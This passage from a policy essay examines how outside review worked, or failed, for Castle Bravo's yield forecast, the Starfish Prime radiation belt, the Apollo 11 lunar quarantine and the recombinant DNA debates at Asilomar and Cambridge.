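The forecast came from the laboratory's own calculations, and Bates and Chadwick mention no outside check of them. They think physicists should have expected the reaction, given what was known by 1954 about how lithium-7 nuclei decay. A reviewer asked to list what the calculations left out might therefore have identified the reaction from the existing literature.

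However, Bates and Chadwick, who work at Los Alamos, also conclude that the usual explanation is false. When they ran the laboratory's modern bomb-simulation codes on Bravo, the lithium-7 reactions added little to the yield. At their request, the Livermore laboratory checked with its own codes and got similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other flaw, perhaps in the equations that describe how materials behave under extreme heat and pressure, but few documents survive and the real cause may never be known. Outsiders cannot run these codes, so they have to take the result largely on trust. But the result doesn't make Los Alamos look better, since it leaves the laboratory's mistake unexplained.

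If they are right, a reviewer who spotted the missing reaction in 1953 would have found a real error, but correcting it would have left the forecast almost as wrong as before. Finding an error shows that reviewers looked hard, but the corrected answer may still be unsafe to rely on.

The fallout spread over 7,000 square miles. It reached Rongelap, an inhabited atoll about 100 miles east of Bikini, and the Americans took about two days to evacuate the people there. It also fell on American servicemen and on a Japanese trawler, the Lucky Dragon. All 23 men aboard the trawler developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog calls Bravo the greatest single radiological disaster in American history.

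None of these people had a say in the test. The islanders' position was especially weak because the United States, which built the bomb, also had the authority to act on their behalf, as it governed the Marshall Islands under a United Nations trusteeship.

### What two calculations can show

Ord uses the failed Bravo forecast to question whether the chance of a major error in the wartime ignition calculation was below 1%. The comparison is somewhat persuasive, because the scientists had spent much longer on the Bravo forecast and knew more about fusion by then.

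The sample is tiny. If someone had picked two of the laboratory's calculations at random and found one wrong, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate would run from about 1% to about 99%. That result would be slight evidence against a rate below 1%, and almost no evidence of anything else.

The pair is not a random sample either, since Bravo is famous because its forecast failed. Suppose, for illustration, that the laboratory made 50 comparable forecasts and a historian searches them for a failure. If 1% of such forecasts go wrong, the historian has about a 40% chance of finding at least one. If 10% go wrong, the chance is over 99%. Finding a failure this way therefore favours the higher rate by only about 2.5 to 1, whereas one failure in a random pair would favour it by about 9 to 1. A proper estimate of argument error needs the full list of forecasts, including the correct ones.

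The ignition calculation also had a far wider margin for error than the Bravo forecast. Ord's parallel is closest if, as the usual account holds, Bravo's designers left out a nuclear reaction, because such an omission was also the main worry about LA-602. The parallel is weaker if the error concerned how compressed bomb materials behave.

Still, Ord needs only the fact that the forecast failed, so the reason matters less to his argument. Bravo is good evidence that able people with years of work behind them can be wrong about a fusion explosion without knowing it, but weak evidence of how often this happens.

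### Starfish Prime and the artificial belt

In 1958 the physicist James Van Allen discovered that the Earth's magnetic field traps fast-moving particles in belts. The military was already planning to add to them, and that year it exploded three small bombs of one to two kilotons high above the South Atlantic in a project called Argus. Satellite instruments detected new belts of electrons that lasted several weeks. Two much larger tests over the Pacific, Teak and Orange, also left belts, and Teak's faded within days.

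By 1962, scientists had results from something like staged testing, but none of the earlier tests closely resembled Starfish Prime. *United States High-Altitude Test Experiences* (Hoerlin, 1976), a Los Alamos review, gives figures that show the differences. Teak exploded at 77 kilometres, and only about one in ten million of its electrons stayed trapped. Starfish Prime exploded at 400 kilometres with a yield of 1.4 megatons, and about 5% of its electrons stayed trapped. The Argus tests were high enough, but their bombs were roughly a thousand times weaker, and their electrons entered the magnetic field about two Earth radii from the planet's centre, where magnetic disturbances clear them within weeks. Most of the Starfish electrons settled much closer in, where little removes them except occasional collisions with stray atoms.

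Scientists knew such forecasts were uncertain. Before Teak, Hans Bethe wrote that conditions at high altitude made it "very difficult to make definite predictions". Some people also asked beforehand whether Teak and Orange would burn a hole in the ozone layer. The discussions were inconclusive, but the general feeling was that the bombs would create about as much ozone as they destroyed, and the tests went ahead. Hoerlin thinks they did the layer little or no damage, but notes that nobody paid the question much attention afterwards.

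Official statements in 1962 were more confident. At a press conference in May, Kennedy said that Van Allen did not expect the test to affect the Van Allen belt.

The best-known objector was Sir Bernard Lovell, who directed the Jodrell Bank radio observatory in England. In a speech that same month, he asked the United States to carry out such projects only by agreement with the international scientific unions. He also worried about Project West Ford, an air force plan to put a band of metal needles into orbit, and feared that the two projects could start a chain of events ending in "the destruction of astronomy on Earth". The journal *Nature* published several editorials expressing a similar view. The United States had announced the yield, height and time of the explosion in advance, but Lovell had no way to make anyone respond to his objections.

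The explosion raised the number of electrons in the inner radiation belt by several orders of magnitude. Ariel, a British-American satellite, began to fail four days later as the radiation wore out its solar cells. Transit 4B stopped transmitting in early August, and Traac, a research satellite, stopped about ten days later. Hoerlin counts only these three as casualties. Stassinopoulos (2015), in *The STARFISH Exo-atmospheric, High-altitude Nuclear Weapons Test*, written for NASA, counts seven satellites lost within months. They include Telstar, a communications satellite launched the day after the test, which received an estimated 100 times the expected dose.

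The belt was a danger to people as well. Four months after the test, by Hoerlin's estimate, an astronaut in a heavily shielded craft in polar orbit could have received at least 60 rads a day. (A rad is a unit of absorbed radiation, and a few hundred in a short time can kill.)

Early predictions of how long the belt would last ranged from months to a few years. About 10% of the trapped electrons were still there after a year, and National Geographic's *Why the U.S. once set off a nuclear bomb in space* reports that the belt lasted at least ten years. Starfish Prime's effects were therefore reversible, but only by waiting, and satellites that passed through the belt in the meantime were at risk of damage.

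Hoerlin, who was assessing his own laboratory's tests, argues that the knowledge gained outweighed the damage. Physicists learned much about Earth's magnetic field by watching the electrons drift and decay, and a tracer in the bomb helped them follow air movements in the stratosphere. But these benefits went mostly to scientists, while Britain, which had not agreed to the experiment, suffered part of the damage.

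An objection from James Webb, the head of NASA, did change what happened next. He asked Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, and reportedly Kennedy himself, for future nuclear explosions in space to take place at lower altitudes. As a result, the government cancelled Uracca, a small test that Los Alamos wanted to conduct at 1,300 kilometres. Hoerlin regretted this "highly emotional response", since by his figures Uracca would have added less than 1% to the belt. Webb had no better science than Lovell, and some of the early claims that alarmed NASA were wrong by a factor of ten. But he ran an agency with satellites and a manned space programme to protect, and could get a hearing at the White House.

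### The memorandum of April 1963

On 17 April 1963 Kennedy turned this kind of intervention into a procedure. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 235* (1963) covered any large experiment that might have "significant or protracted effects" on the environment. It also covered experiments that might merely provoke allegations of such effects, even if the agency in charge was sure that the allegations were unfounded. Its steps were as follows:

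1. The head of the agency that wants the experiment tells the president's science adviser early enough for the government to change, postpone or cancel it.
2. The agency writes a detailed evaluation of the experiment's importance and its possible direct and indirect effects.
3. The science adviser checks that somebody has properly weighed the need for the experiment against the possible harm.
4. The adviser recommends a decision to the president, and may first ask the agency for more studies or carry out an independent one.
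5. No experiment that may have significant or lasting adverse effects goes ahead without the president's prior approval.
6. If the experiment has major implications for national security, as an atmospheric nuclear test does, the national security adviser decides case by case how to review it.
7. After approval, the government explains the experiment to the public early and widely, as far as security allows.
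8. If the harm might reach beyond the United States, the government may consult the National Academy of Sciences or international bodies, but it keeps the final decision.

This was much better than the arrangements for Trinity. The science adviser did not work for the agency proposing the experiment and could gather separate evidence, and a refusal by the president would have been binding. An allegation was enough to bring an experiment under the rule, so builders could not avoid review by saying they were confident. Wiesner, to whom Webb had complained, now had to review such proposals. The JFK Library's *NSAM 235, Large-Scale Scientific or Technological Experiments with Possible Adverse Environmental Effects* (1963) lists both men among the memorandum's recipients.

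The weakest part is step 6. Starfish Prime was a nuclear test with major implications for national security, so under the new rule it would have gone to the national security adviser, who could have chosen a very light review. The rule also did little for affected people. The public would hear about an experiment only after its approval, when objections were least likely to matter, and foreigners would be consulted only if Washington chose to do so. The memorandum was confidential, so people outside the government could not have known that raising an alarm might set off a review.

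### The directive of 1977 and launches of nuclear material

President Carter's administration replaced the memorandum on 14 December 1977 with Presidential Directive NSC-25 (PD/NSC-25). The directive still covered experiments that might have large-scale environmental effects, and added the launch of nuclear systems into space. Some spacecraft carry plutonium, whose heat is used to generate electricity where sunlight is weak, and an accident at launch or on re-entry could scatter it. The directive's best-known uses were for such launches, including those of the Galileo probe to Jupiter in 1989 and the Cassini probe to Saturn in 1997.

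No refusal under either the memorandum or the directive appears to be on the public record. They may still have had an effect, because an agency that expects a hard review may redesign a project or never propose it, and such decisions leave few traces. But the one cancellation Hoerlin describes, Uracca, came from Webb's lobbying, apparently before the memorandum existed. Within four months of the memorandum, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. Los Alamos credits the public outcry over Castle Bravo with contributing to the treaty. The treaty ended the type of experiment that had led Kennedy to write the rule, and it bound the national security officials whom step 6 had left free to choose their own review.

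The directive is still partly in force. In the White House's *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems* (2019), President Trump changed the procedure for launches by replacing the ninth paragraph of the 1977 text, but he left the rules for other experiments in place. Government launches now fall into three tiers, based partly on the chance that some member of the public receives a large dose of radiation. The doses are in rem, a unit of radiation's effect on the body, and an American receives roughly 0.3 rem a year from natural sources.

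| Tier | Main launches covered | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| I | Smaller amounts of radioactive material | Head of the agency that wants the launch |
| II | Larger amounts, a chance of at least one in a million of a dose between 5 and 25 rem, or a reactor with low-enriched uranium | Head of the same agency, after an outside review |
| III | A chance of at least one in a million of a dose above 25 rem, or a reactor with any other nuclear fuel | The president or, for civilian launches, the White House science office |

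The agency that wants the launch is responsible for the safety analysis, which helps to determine the tier. If the analysis mistakenly puts the chance of a large dose below one in a million, the launch can therefore avoid the review most likely to catch the mistake. For Tiers II and III, a board drawn from several government departments reads the analysis and points out gaps. The board joins early, while the designers can still make changes, but under the memorandum it "is not tasked with repeating or conducting its own analysis". It can only recommend that somebody else do more work, whereas the science adviser of 1963 could commission an independent study. The agency under review can also restrict which board members take part when national security requires it.

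This procedure will soon be used more often. An executive order of December 2025 calls for nuclear reactors in orbit and on the Moon, with a lunar reactor ready for launch by 2030 (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Launches a New Age of American Space Achievement*, 2025). NASA's own administrator can approve the launch of a NASA reactor if it uses low-enriched uranium and the safety analysis finds a small enough risk of a large radiation dose. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House (2026) told agencies to look for "efficiencies" in safety analysis and launch approval to meet their deadlines, and suggested that they accept each other's safety analyses. Companies competing to supply NASA must test their hardware on the ground, but the memorandum leaves open whether anyone must test a complete reactor system there before it flies.

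## The quarantine of the Apollo astronauts

When the crew of Apollo 11 returned from the first Moon landing in July 1969, nobody could rule out that they were carrying living organisms. Few scientists expected life on the Moon, but if lunar microbes had escaped and could multiply on Earth, nobody could have removed them. NASA therefore isolated the astronauts and their rocks for weeks, and a committee from several government agencies reviewed its plans. The largest gap in the isolation was at the capsule's landing site in the Pacific Ocean, and the committee had objected to this gap long before the launch.

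### The fear of lunar organisms

In 1960 the Space Science Board, an advisory body of the National Academy of Sciences, recommended a national quarantine policy for material from other worlds. Two years later, biologists at a summer study in Iowa wrote that bringing "destructive alien organisms" to Earth could be a disaster. The astronomer Carl Sagan warned that microbes might survive just under the Moon's surface. A congressional memo compared the possible result to the arrival of measles in Polynesia, where people had no immunity. Some scientists also feared that an organism harmless on the Moon would grow out of control in Earth's far richer conditions. David Compton's NASA history *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, available online at Apollo Explorer, explains that the early warnings had little effect, partly because nobody at NASA represented biology.

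A conference that the Board convened in July 1964 recommended a strict quarantine of at least three weeks for the astronauts. Its report cautioned that failing to find life on the Moon would not prove there was none. Someone at the Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston, which managed the Apollo flights, pencilled "Like witches" beside that sentence.

NASA and the Public Health Service debated the quarantine in Houston in September 1965. Elbert King, a NASA geologist, said that the lunar surface was about as sterile as anyone could design, a waterless vacuum with intense ultraviolet light and severe temperature swings. James Goddard of the Public Health Service asked whether anyone could be certain that nothing lived anywhere on the Moon, perhaps in a sheltered spot, and nobody could. The health officials added that they would refuse to let the Apollo crews into the country if NASA handled them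 as it had handled earlier crews. King's argument was good, and he turned out to be right, but the astronauts were going to dig, and his argument applied only to the exposed surface.

### A committee that could not act without NASA

In January 1966 NASA began setting up the Interagency Committee on Back Contamination. Back contamination means bringing alien organisms to Earth. *Restricted by Whom?* (Pugel, 2017) counts eleven members: two from the Public Health Service, one each from the Department of Agriculture, the Department of the Interior and the National Academy of Sciences, and six from NASA. David Sencer, who ran the government's Communicable Disease Center, chaired the committee.

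Two of these agencies had legal authority of their own. The Public Health Service could quarantine anything that might bring a communicable disease into the country, and the Department of Agriculture had a similar mandate for threats to plants and animals. At first the regulators insisted on final approval of everything that affected containment. According to Michael Meltzer's *When Biospheres Collide* (NASA, 2015), the agencies agreed on 24 August 1967, after more than 18 months of negotiation, to take no action that might affect the lunar programme without the unanimous recommendation of the agencies on the committee. NASA was one of them, so it could block any such action. In return, NASA promised to consult the committee before doing anything that might compromise containment, unless the safety of the mission required it. Meltzer points out that NASA could have claimed this exception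 for almost anything it wanted to do.

Compton writes that the committee had authority to impose its requirements on Apollo, while Pugel found that NASA regarded it as advisory and that the committee's terms included no voting procedure. The 1967 agreement fits Pugel's account better. NASA also applied Kennedy's 1963 memorandum on hazardous experiments to the Apollo launches, but a president was unlikely to judge a Moon landing sceptically.

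The committee's members helped to secure the Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston, for which NASA asked Congress for $9.1 million. The returning crew would live in isolation behind its sealed barriers while technicians exposed plants and animals to lunar dust. Members of Congress questioned the plan closely in open hearings, and one asked why NASA didn't put the laboratory on an island. This was far more public debate than anyone had allowed before the Trinity test, though it was mostly about money and location.

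*Quarantine Schemes for Manned Lunar Missions* (Interagency Committee on Back Contamination, 1967) gives the rules for releasing the astronauts. They could leave after about 21 days if they stayed healthy, or if doctors traced any illness to an earthly or non-infectious cause. An unexplained illness could extend the quarantine. NASA counted the 21 days from when the crew closed the hatch on the Moon, so the total included the journey home. Three weeks was long enough to reveal a fast infection, but nobody knew how long an unknown organism might take to cause symptoms.

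The planners also assumed that saving a human life took precedence over quarantine. If an astronaut became dangerously ill, NASA would move him to an ordinary hospital. Sagan and the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal noticed that under this rule an astronaut would leave isolation sooner if a lunar microbe made him sicker, although Compton thought nobody had contested the rule.

### The argument over the capsule

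The committee wanted the recovery ship to hoist the capsule aboard unopened, with the crew inside, and seal it in a van. NASA had serious objections. It calculated that without good ventilation or extra cooling, the astronauts could not survive in the capsule while it floated in equatorial waters. In eight-foot swells, the lift could put 44,000 pounds on cranes with a limit of 32,000. An aircraft carrier might also drift into the capsule.

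The next idea was a filter on the air vent. According to NASA figures cited by Meltzer, a filter that removed 99.9% of bacteria would have cut airflow by about 83%. A fan strong enough to compensate would have needed 325 watts instead of 15 and added about 470 pounds. NASA rejected this as impractical.

In October 1966 the committee gave way because of a calculation. On the way home, the cabin air would pass again and again through canisters of lithium hydroxide, which absorbs carbon dioxide and also traps dust. The canisters reportedly caught 43 to 50% of particles on each pass. The air made 180 passes a day, or about 470 in the 63-hour journey. If the air mixes evenly and each pass catches 45%, then:

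fraction of dust left = e^(−0.45 × 470) ≈ 10⁻⁹²

Houston's modelling gave essentially this result, but the tiny number depended on the unsafe assumption that all the dust would be floating in the air. Dust stuck to a glove or lodged in an astronaut's lungs would never reach a canister. NASA expected dirt to float because it had done so on 19 earlier flights, but none of those crews had walked on the Moon.

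In 1968, after scientists outside the government raised concerns, the committee again asked for a filter. Wolf Vishniac, the biologist who represented the National Academy of Sciences, suggested that swimmers fit a filter and a powered fan over the outside of the vents before anyone opened the hatch. NASA thought this too dangerous for the swimmers. Vishniac called it "irresponsible" to leave such a large breach, and complained that Apollo was "moving at a pace which we cannot stop".

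Sencer wrote to NASA's head, Thomas Paine, on 7 April 1969 that opening the capsule at sea violated the whole idea of containment and made the rest of the quarantine useless. According to Compton, he also told Paine that the committee had considered recommending a delay but had decided instead to demand a filter on later missions, and on the first one only if fitting it would not delay the launch. The letter led to new studies, but in May Houston presented much the same plan, with stricter cleaning, and the committee found it generally acceptable for the first flight.

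Meltzer suggests that Sencer may not have wanted to be remembered as the man who stopped the country from meeting Kennedy's goal of landing on the Moon by the end of the decade. But almost nine months of the decade remained, and Apollo 12 landed that November, so the country might still have met the deadline after a short delay. The committee never forced NASA to show how long the work would take.

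### The return of Apollo 11

The first quarantine barrier failed on the Moon. Dust got everywhere in Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin's lander, so they slept in their helmets and gloves. They could clean up some of it, but they had already been breathing it.

The second breach came during the descent to Earth, when the capsule vented its cabin air into the atmosphere to protect the crew from carbon dioxide poisoning, according to Space.com's *The Apollo moon landing was real, but NASA's quarantine procedure was not*. After splashdown, a navy swimmer opened the hatch, threw in three isolation garments (plastic coveralls with respirators), and closed it again. The astronauts put them on and climbed out into a raft, where the swimmer was supposed to spray them and the hatch with disinfectant. They later found salt water inside the garments, which suggests they leaked.

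A helicopter took the astronauts to the aircraft carrier Hornet, where they entered a converted travel trailer. The trailer then traveled to Houston by ship, aircraft and truck with the astronauts sealed inside.

The laboratory was barely ready for the astronauts. An inspection in December 1968 had identified 140 deficiencies. In a rehearsal the following March, every laboratory in the building had a containment failure and all the mice died. The committee's inspection team visited in late May and listed further changes, but Meltzer notes that the committee did not plan to return to check that NASA had made them. It deferred to NASA's own managers, relying on certificates they signed. They signed the last one less than 24 hours before splashdown, when the astronauts were already on their way home and a refusal could have achieved little.

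On 25 July a photo technician, Terry Slezak, picked up a film magazine that Aldrin had dropped on the Moon and found black dust on his hand. Within two weeks, a torn glove and a leaking steriliser had exposed six more people, who joined the quarantine. Drains also overflowed and sewer lines bubbled. Nobody fell ill, and the astronauts left quarantine on the evening of 10 August, a few hours before their official release time.

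### What NASA knew and what it told the public

The environmental historian Dagomar Degroot searched the archives for a 2023 paper in the journal *Isis*. IFLScience quotes the paper as saying, "The quarantine protocol looked like a success only because it was not needed." As Scoles reported in *Cosmic luck*, Degroot concluded that the protections were more inadequate than had been widely known, and that officials had oversold their ability to contain a lunar organism. Degroot thinks that if the Moon had harboured the kind of microbes that scientists considered most likely, they would probably have infected the crew, escaped into the Pacific and got out of the laboratory.

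NASA's public statements support the charge of overselling. In June 1969 Colonel John Pickering, who directed its lunar receiving operations and sat on the committee, assured reporters that the facilities and procedures were well beyond the state of the art. A press release promised that NASA was taking "all precautions". By then the committee had been protesting about the splashdown for more than a year. NASA took ten hours to tell the press about Slezak's hand, and it concealed the quarantine of most of the 19 people isolated. After Apollo 12 a torn glove sent 11 geologists into isolation, and the public was not told about that either.

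Some committee members went to the press about the risk at splashdown, and before the launch Time's *Is the Earth Safe From Lunar Contamination?* told readers that organisms might escape when the capsule vented and the hatch opened. Attentive Americans could therefore have known about the biggest gap in the quarantine and complained to Congress, but the public heard much less about the failures inside the laboratory. People in other countries would have shared any harm but had no seat on the committee.

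### Whether opening the capsule was defensible

NASA's officials had a reasonable case. They believed the Moon was almost certainly sterile, and they weighed the remote danger of contamination against the serious danger to three men in a hot capsule hanging from a crane.

A low chance of a plague was not enough to justify opening the capsule, however. If keeping it sealed had carried a 1% chance of killing the three crew members, the expected loss would have been 0.03 lives. About 3.6 billion people were alive in 1969, so opening the capsule would have had a higher expected death toll if it raised the chance of a plague that killed everyone by more than about one in 120 billion. Nobody could have had grounds for confidence that the added risk was below that threshold, because no one had sampled the Moon before.

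A better defence of opening the hatch is that sealing the capsule might have made little difference, because a lunar microbe would have escaped a few days later anyway if the astronauts were infected and the laboratory leaked. Vishniac had argued in 1967 that extraterrestrial organisms, if they existed, would eventually reach Earth however strict the precautions. But this is also an argument against relying on the quarantine at all. The question then becomes whether to bring people back from the Moon before anyone had tested its soil, which the committee had no mandate to consider.

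NASA had also created part of the conflict between the crew's safety and containment. Biologists had warned of the danger before engineers settled the capsule's design. George Mueller, the head of manned flight, admitted to Congress in 1966 that NASA should have seen the need for the laboratory in 1961. By 1969 the only safe way to contain the capsule was to redesign it, which would have taken time.

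The review found a real error, and mainly members from outside NASA pressed the point before the flight. The review failed because they could not make NASA correct the error. The regulators had given up their separate vetoes in 1967, and in 1969 the committee asked for a filter only if it would not delay the launch. NASA's engineers also made concessions, accepting a costly laboratory and weeks of isolation that many of them thought pointless, but none of these changed the landing date.

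### The end of quarantine and the samples from Mars

In January 1970, after two landings had produced no sign of life, the committee recommended ending crew quarantine. The Space Science Board kept it for Apollo 13, which was aiming for different terrain, and NASA kept it for Apollo 14 because its crew would bring back a deep soil core. Compton dates the decision to stop to April 1971, after tests had again found nothing. This was sensible staged testing, in which each relaxation of the rules followed new evidence. Being strict was also easy, because three more weeks in isolation threatened no deadline.

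Mars is more likely than the Moon to harbour life, and planners still argue over what to copy from Apollo. Spry, a planetary protection specialist, told Scientific American that nobody should revive the old protocol exactly, and favours an isolation facility on Earth built to the highest biosafety level. In 2026 a specialist in invasive species and a former Pentagon strategist proposed putting the first quarantine laboratory on the Moon, according to Gizmodo's *Biologists Want NASA to Build a Quarantine Lab for Alien Germs*. That would keep a leak away from Earth's living things, but building and staffing a laboratory there would be difficult, and even in Houston technicians had trouble with gloves and drains. Scientists could also study the material on Mars, which would be slower and more expensive.

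A robotic mission would at least avoid the hardest choice of 1969, because rocks, unlike astronauts, don't need fresh air. More agencies would also have grounds to review it. Pugel lists environmental and workplace safety regulators that did not exist when Apollo 11 flew, and notes that the 1977 presidential directive on large experiments also covers returned samples.

For now there is no approved mission to review. NASA's rover Perseverance has been collecting samples on Mars since 2021, but the last plan to fetch them would have cost about $11 billion and delivered them in 2040. Congress ended support for it in January 2026, according to *The programme to return Perseverance's rock samples from Mars was cancelled* (Brown, 2026). NASA will start a new study of how to retrieve the samples in January 2027 and expects a final report the following winter, according to *NASA's New Mars Sample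 Return Effort Detailed* (David, 2026). Apollo's planners neglected containment at this stage. A requirement for a sealed return would cost least to impose now, before anyone has designed the hardware.

China may bring back Martian samples first. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires countries to avoid harming Earth's environment with extraterrestrial material, but the American rules on containment and testing apply only to missions under US jurisdiction, as the National Academies explain.

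## Recombinant DNA and mirror life, where scientists paused their own work

Apollo's outside reviewers found the gap in the quarantine but could not make NASA close it. In 1974, molecular biologists paused a new kind of experiment that they themselves wanted to do. They had just learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from one organism to DNA from another, usually so that a bacterium would copy the result. Nobody knew whether a bacterium carrying foreign genes might cause disease, or whether anyone could get rid of it if it did. People who want to pause other technologies, including AI, often cite this pause as a model.

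### From one experiment to a moratorium

The first doubts concerned an experiment that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning in 1971. He wanted to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, a bacterium whose other strains live in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen published a simple way to splice genes into bacteria, which made experiments like Berg's possible in many laboratories.

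In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, published an open letter. They asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to oversee experiments on the hazards and to write guidelines. The moratorium had no legal force, but researchers seem to have observed it everywhere. Several signatories gave up a head start in their own field.

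Scientists learned little about the hazards during the pause. Hardly anyone measured them in the seven months before scientists met to decide how to resume, apart from a few tests of how long the laboratory strain survived in volunteers' guts.

### Asilomar and the federal rules

They met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. According to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, the plan had been to convene "involved scientists" from around the world, and most of the 140 or so attendees fitted that description. The organisers also invited a few lawyers and more than a dozen journalists. Nobody represented laboratory technicians or people who lived near the laboratories, although Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, had sent an open letter asking for wider participation.

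The organisers left the technique's use in weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was secretly starting a programme to apply the new genetics to biological weapons. Berg later defended the narrow agenda, saying four days were barely enough for the safety questions.

Many participants disliked restrictions. Near the end, the lawyers explained that a scientist whose organism injured someone could face a ruinous lawsuit, which seems to have made participants take restrictions more seriously. A large majority voted to resume most of the work under safeguards and to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments.

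*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle they agreed on, that containment should match the estimated risk of each experiment. This included physical containment, through safety cabinets, filtered air and restricted entry, and biological containment, through the use of bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. As an illustration, if one bacterium in a million gets past the physical barrier, and one in 100 million of those can survive outside with its foreign DNA, only one in 100 trillion gets past both. The multiplication is valid only if the barriers fail independently and the bacteria really are the weakened kind.

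The NIH turned the principle into guidelines, which it released on 23 June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary tidy laboratory, to P4, a sealed one with airlocks. DNA from monkeys and apes required stricter containment than DNA from other mammals, and DNA from frogs or fish usually required less, because viruses hidden in primate tissue seemed the most likely to infect people. This ranking was reasonable, but it was based on guesses. The guidelines also applied only to research that the NIH funded, and the NIH itself promoted recombinant DNA research.

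Erwin Chargaff, whose chemical measurements had helped others work out the structure of DNA, objected to the whole approach in a letter to *Science* in 1976. He wrote that people could stop splitting the atom or visiting the Moon, but "you cannot recall a new form of life." If an escape is permanent, precautions that make it rarer only delay the harm. Chargaff thought it especially foolish to use a bacterium that has relatives in every human gut.

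The microbiologist Bernard Davis of Harvard answered that a new organism does lasting harm only if it can compete in the wild, and that a laboratory bacterium carrying useless foreign genes would probably lose to its wild relatives. The two men's underlying disagreement was about whether an escaped organism would survive. Experiments could help to settle that, but few people had done any by 1976.

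### The charge that scientists decided in private

Senator Edward Kennedy said in 1975 that the scientists at Asilomar were making public policy, "and they were making it in private." Other critics argued that the meeting's main purpose was to protect scientists' control over their own work. They said the organisers had treated the issue as one of laboratory safety, which made it a question only biologists could answer, and had given Congress a reason to leave them alone by acting first. Later events give this argument some support. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA from 1977 onwards, many biologists lobbied against them, and none became law.

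Defenders reply that outsiders knew about the hazard only because the scientists published it. The scientists also interrupted promising work when nobody could have forced them to, and let reporters watch them argue. Some biologists thought they had gone too far, and Watson later regretted signing the 1974 letter.

Both accounts are plausible, since scientists can sincerely worry about a danger and also want to be the ones who deal with it. The critics' better point is about legitimacy, since the people who would have caught any new disease had no vote at Asilomar, even if the experts acted in good faith. But because the scientists had raised the alarm publicly, one city was able to take up the question itself.

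### The Cambridge review board

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and its own biologists disagreed in public about whether it would be safe. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had feuded with Harvard for years. The City Council held two hearings before overflow crowds, the first on the day the NIH released its guidelines. At the second, on 7 July 1976, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. It also voted to set up an Experimentation Review Board to advise the city. The universities complied, and the council later extended the moratorium until the following February.

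The city manager, James Sullivan, named nine residents to the board (later accounts count seven or eight) and gave them two months, according to Cramer in *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*. The members included a nun who worked as a hospital nurse, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company, a former city councillor and a scholar of urban development. None had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day, but one was a physician certified in infectious diseases.

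Two months was not enough for the board, which met twice a week for four months and, like a jury, heard from scientists on both sides. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, followed by 25 hours of deliberation. The board also visited laboratories and staged a mock trial in which scientists from the two sides could question each other. This was far more outside examination than the calculation about igniting the atmosphere received before Trinity.

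In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones. The main additions were:

- Laboratories had to prepare a safety manual and train everyone who worked at the P3 level.
- P3 experiments had to use specially weakened bacteria.
- Researchers had to check that their bacteria were the strain they were supposed to be, and test them for resistance to common antibiotics.
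- Universities had to watch for the survival or escape of the bacteria, including in the guts of laboratory workers.
- A university's own safety committee had to include someone from the community, and a new city committee would oversee the work.

The third rule required someone to check that the laboratory was using the intended strain, an assumption the federal rules had left largely unchecked. The federal safety case depended on the bacteria being too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and a mix-up or contamination would have removed that protection without anyone noticing. The board did not uncover an error in the biology, and it takes no training in genetics to ask how a laboratory knows which strain is in the flask.

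The council adopted nearly all of this as law in February, again unanimously. The NIH's grant conditions now applied to the research in Cambridge, whoever funded it. Vellucci voted in favour, though The Harvard Crimson described him as "irascible in defeat". When the report arrived, he had thanked its writers and said he hoped that "the Nobel committee won't overlook Cambridge". Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who supported the research, said the spirit of the report was good and hoped it would not "degenerate into politics", according to the Crimson. The halt had little effect at Harvard, where the P3 laboratories would not be ready until May or June, but it had more at MIT, where some P3 laboratories were already waiting.

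This is good evidence, though not proof, that non-experts can judge such a risk if they have months to do it and hear witnesses who disagree. According to Cambridge Day, the scientists in favour had the more polished argument as well as the existing data, and polish can sway a jury more than data. The board might also have reached the same verdict by simply trusting the more eminent side. But it wrote its own conditions and insisted in its report that such decisions should not belong to "the inner circles of the scientific establishment".

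The process was about as legitimate for people in Cambridge as any in the history of these gambles. They could attend open hearings, the board could have recommended a ban, and an elected council made the decision. People in the next town had none of this, although an escaped bacterium would have reached them as easily. The city continued to monitor the research afterwards. *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (Dahl, 1977) reported that in December 1977 three former board members were advising the new Cambridge Biohazards Committee to carry out a broad review of the research.

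### How the rules were relaxed

That same week, another overflow crowd came to a meeting at NIH headquarters on whether to relax the federal guidelines (Carlson and Goldhaber 1977, *Recombinant DNA*). Specialists in gut infections had already met in June 1977 at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether inserted DNA could turn the standard laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, into an epidemic germ. They concluded that it could not, because decades in the laboratory had left K-12 poorly equipped to live in the gut. It soon disappeared from volunteers who swallowed it. Biologists also discovered in 1977 that many animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so a bacterium given a random piece of animal DNA would seldom make a working animal protein from it.

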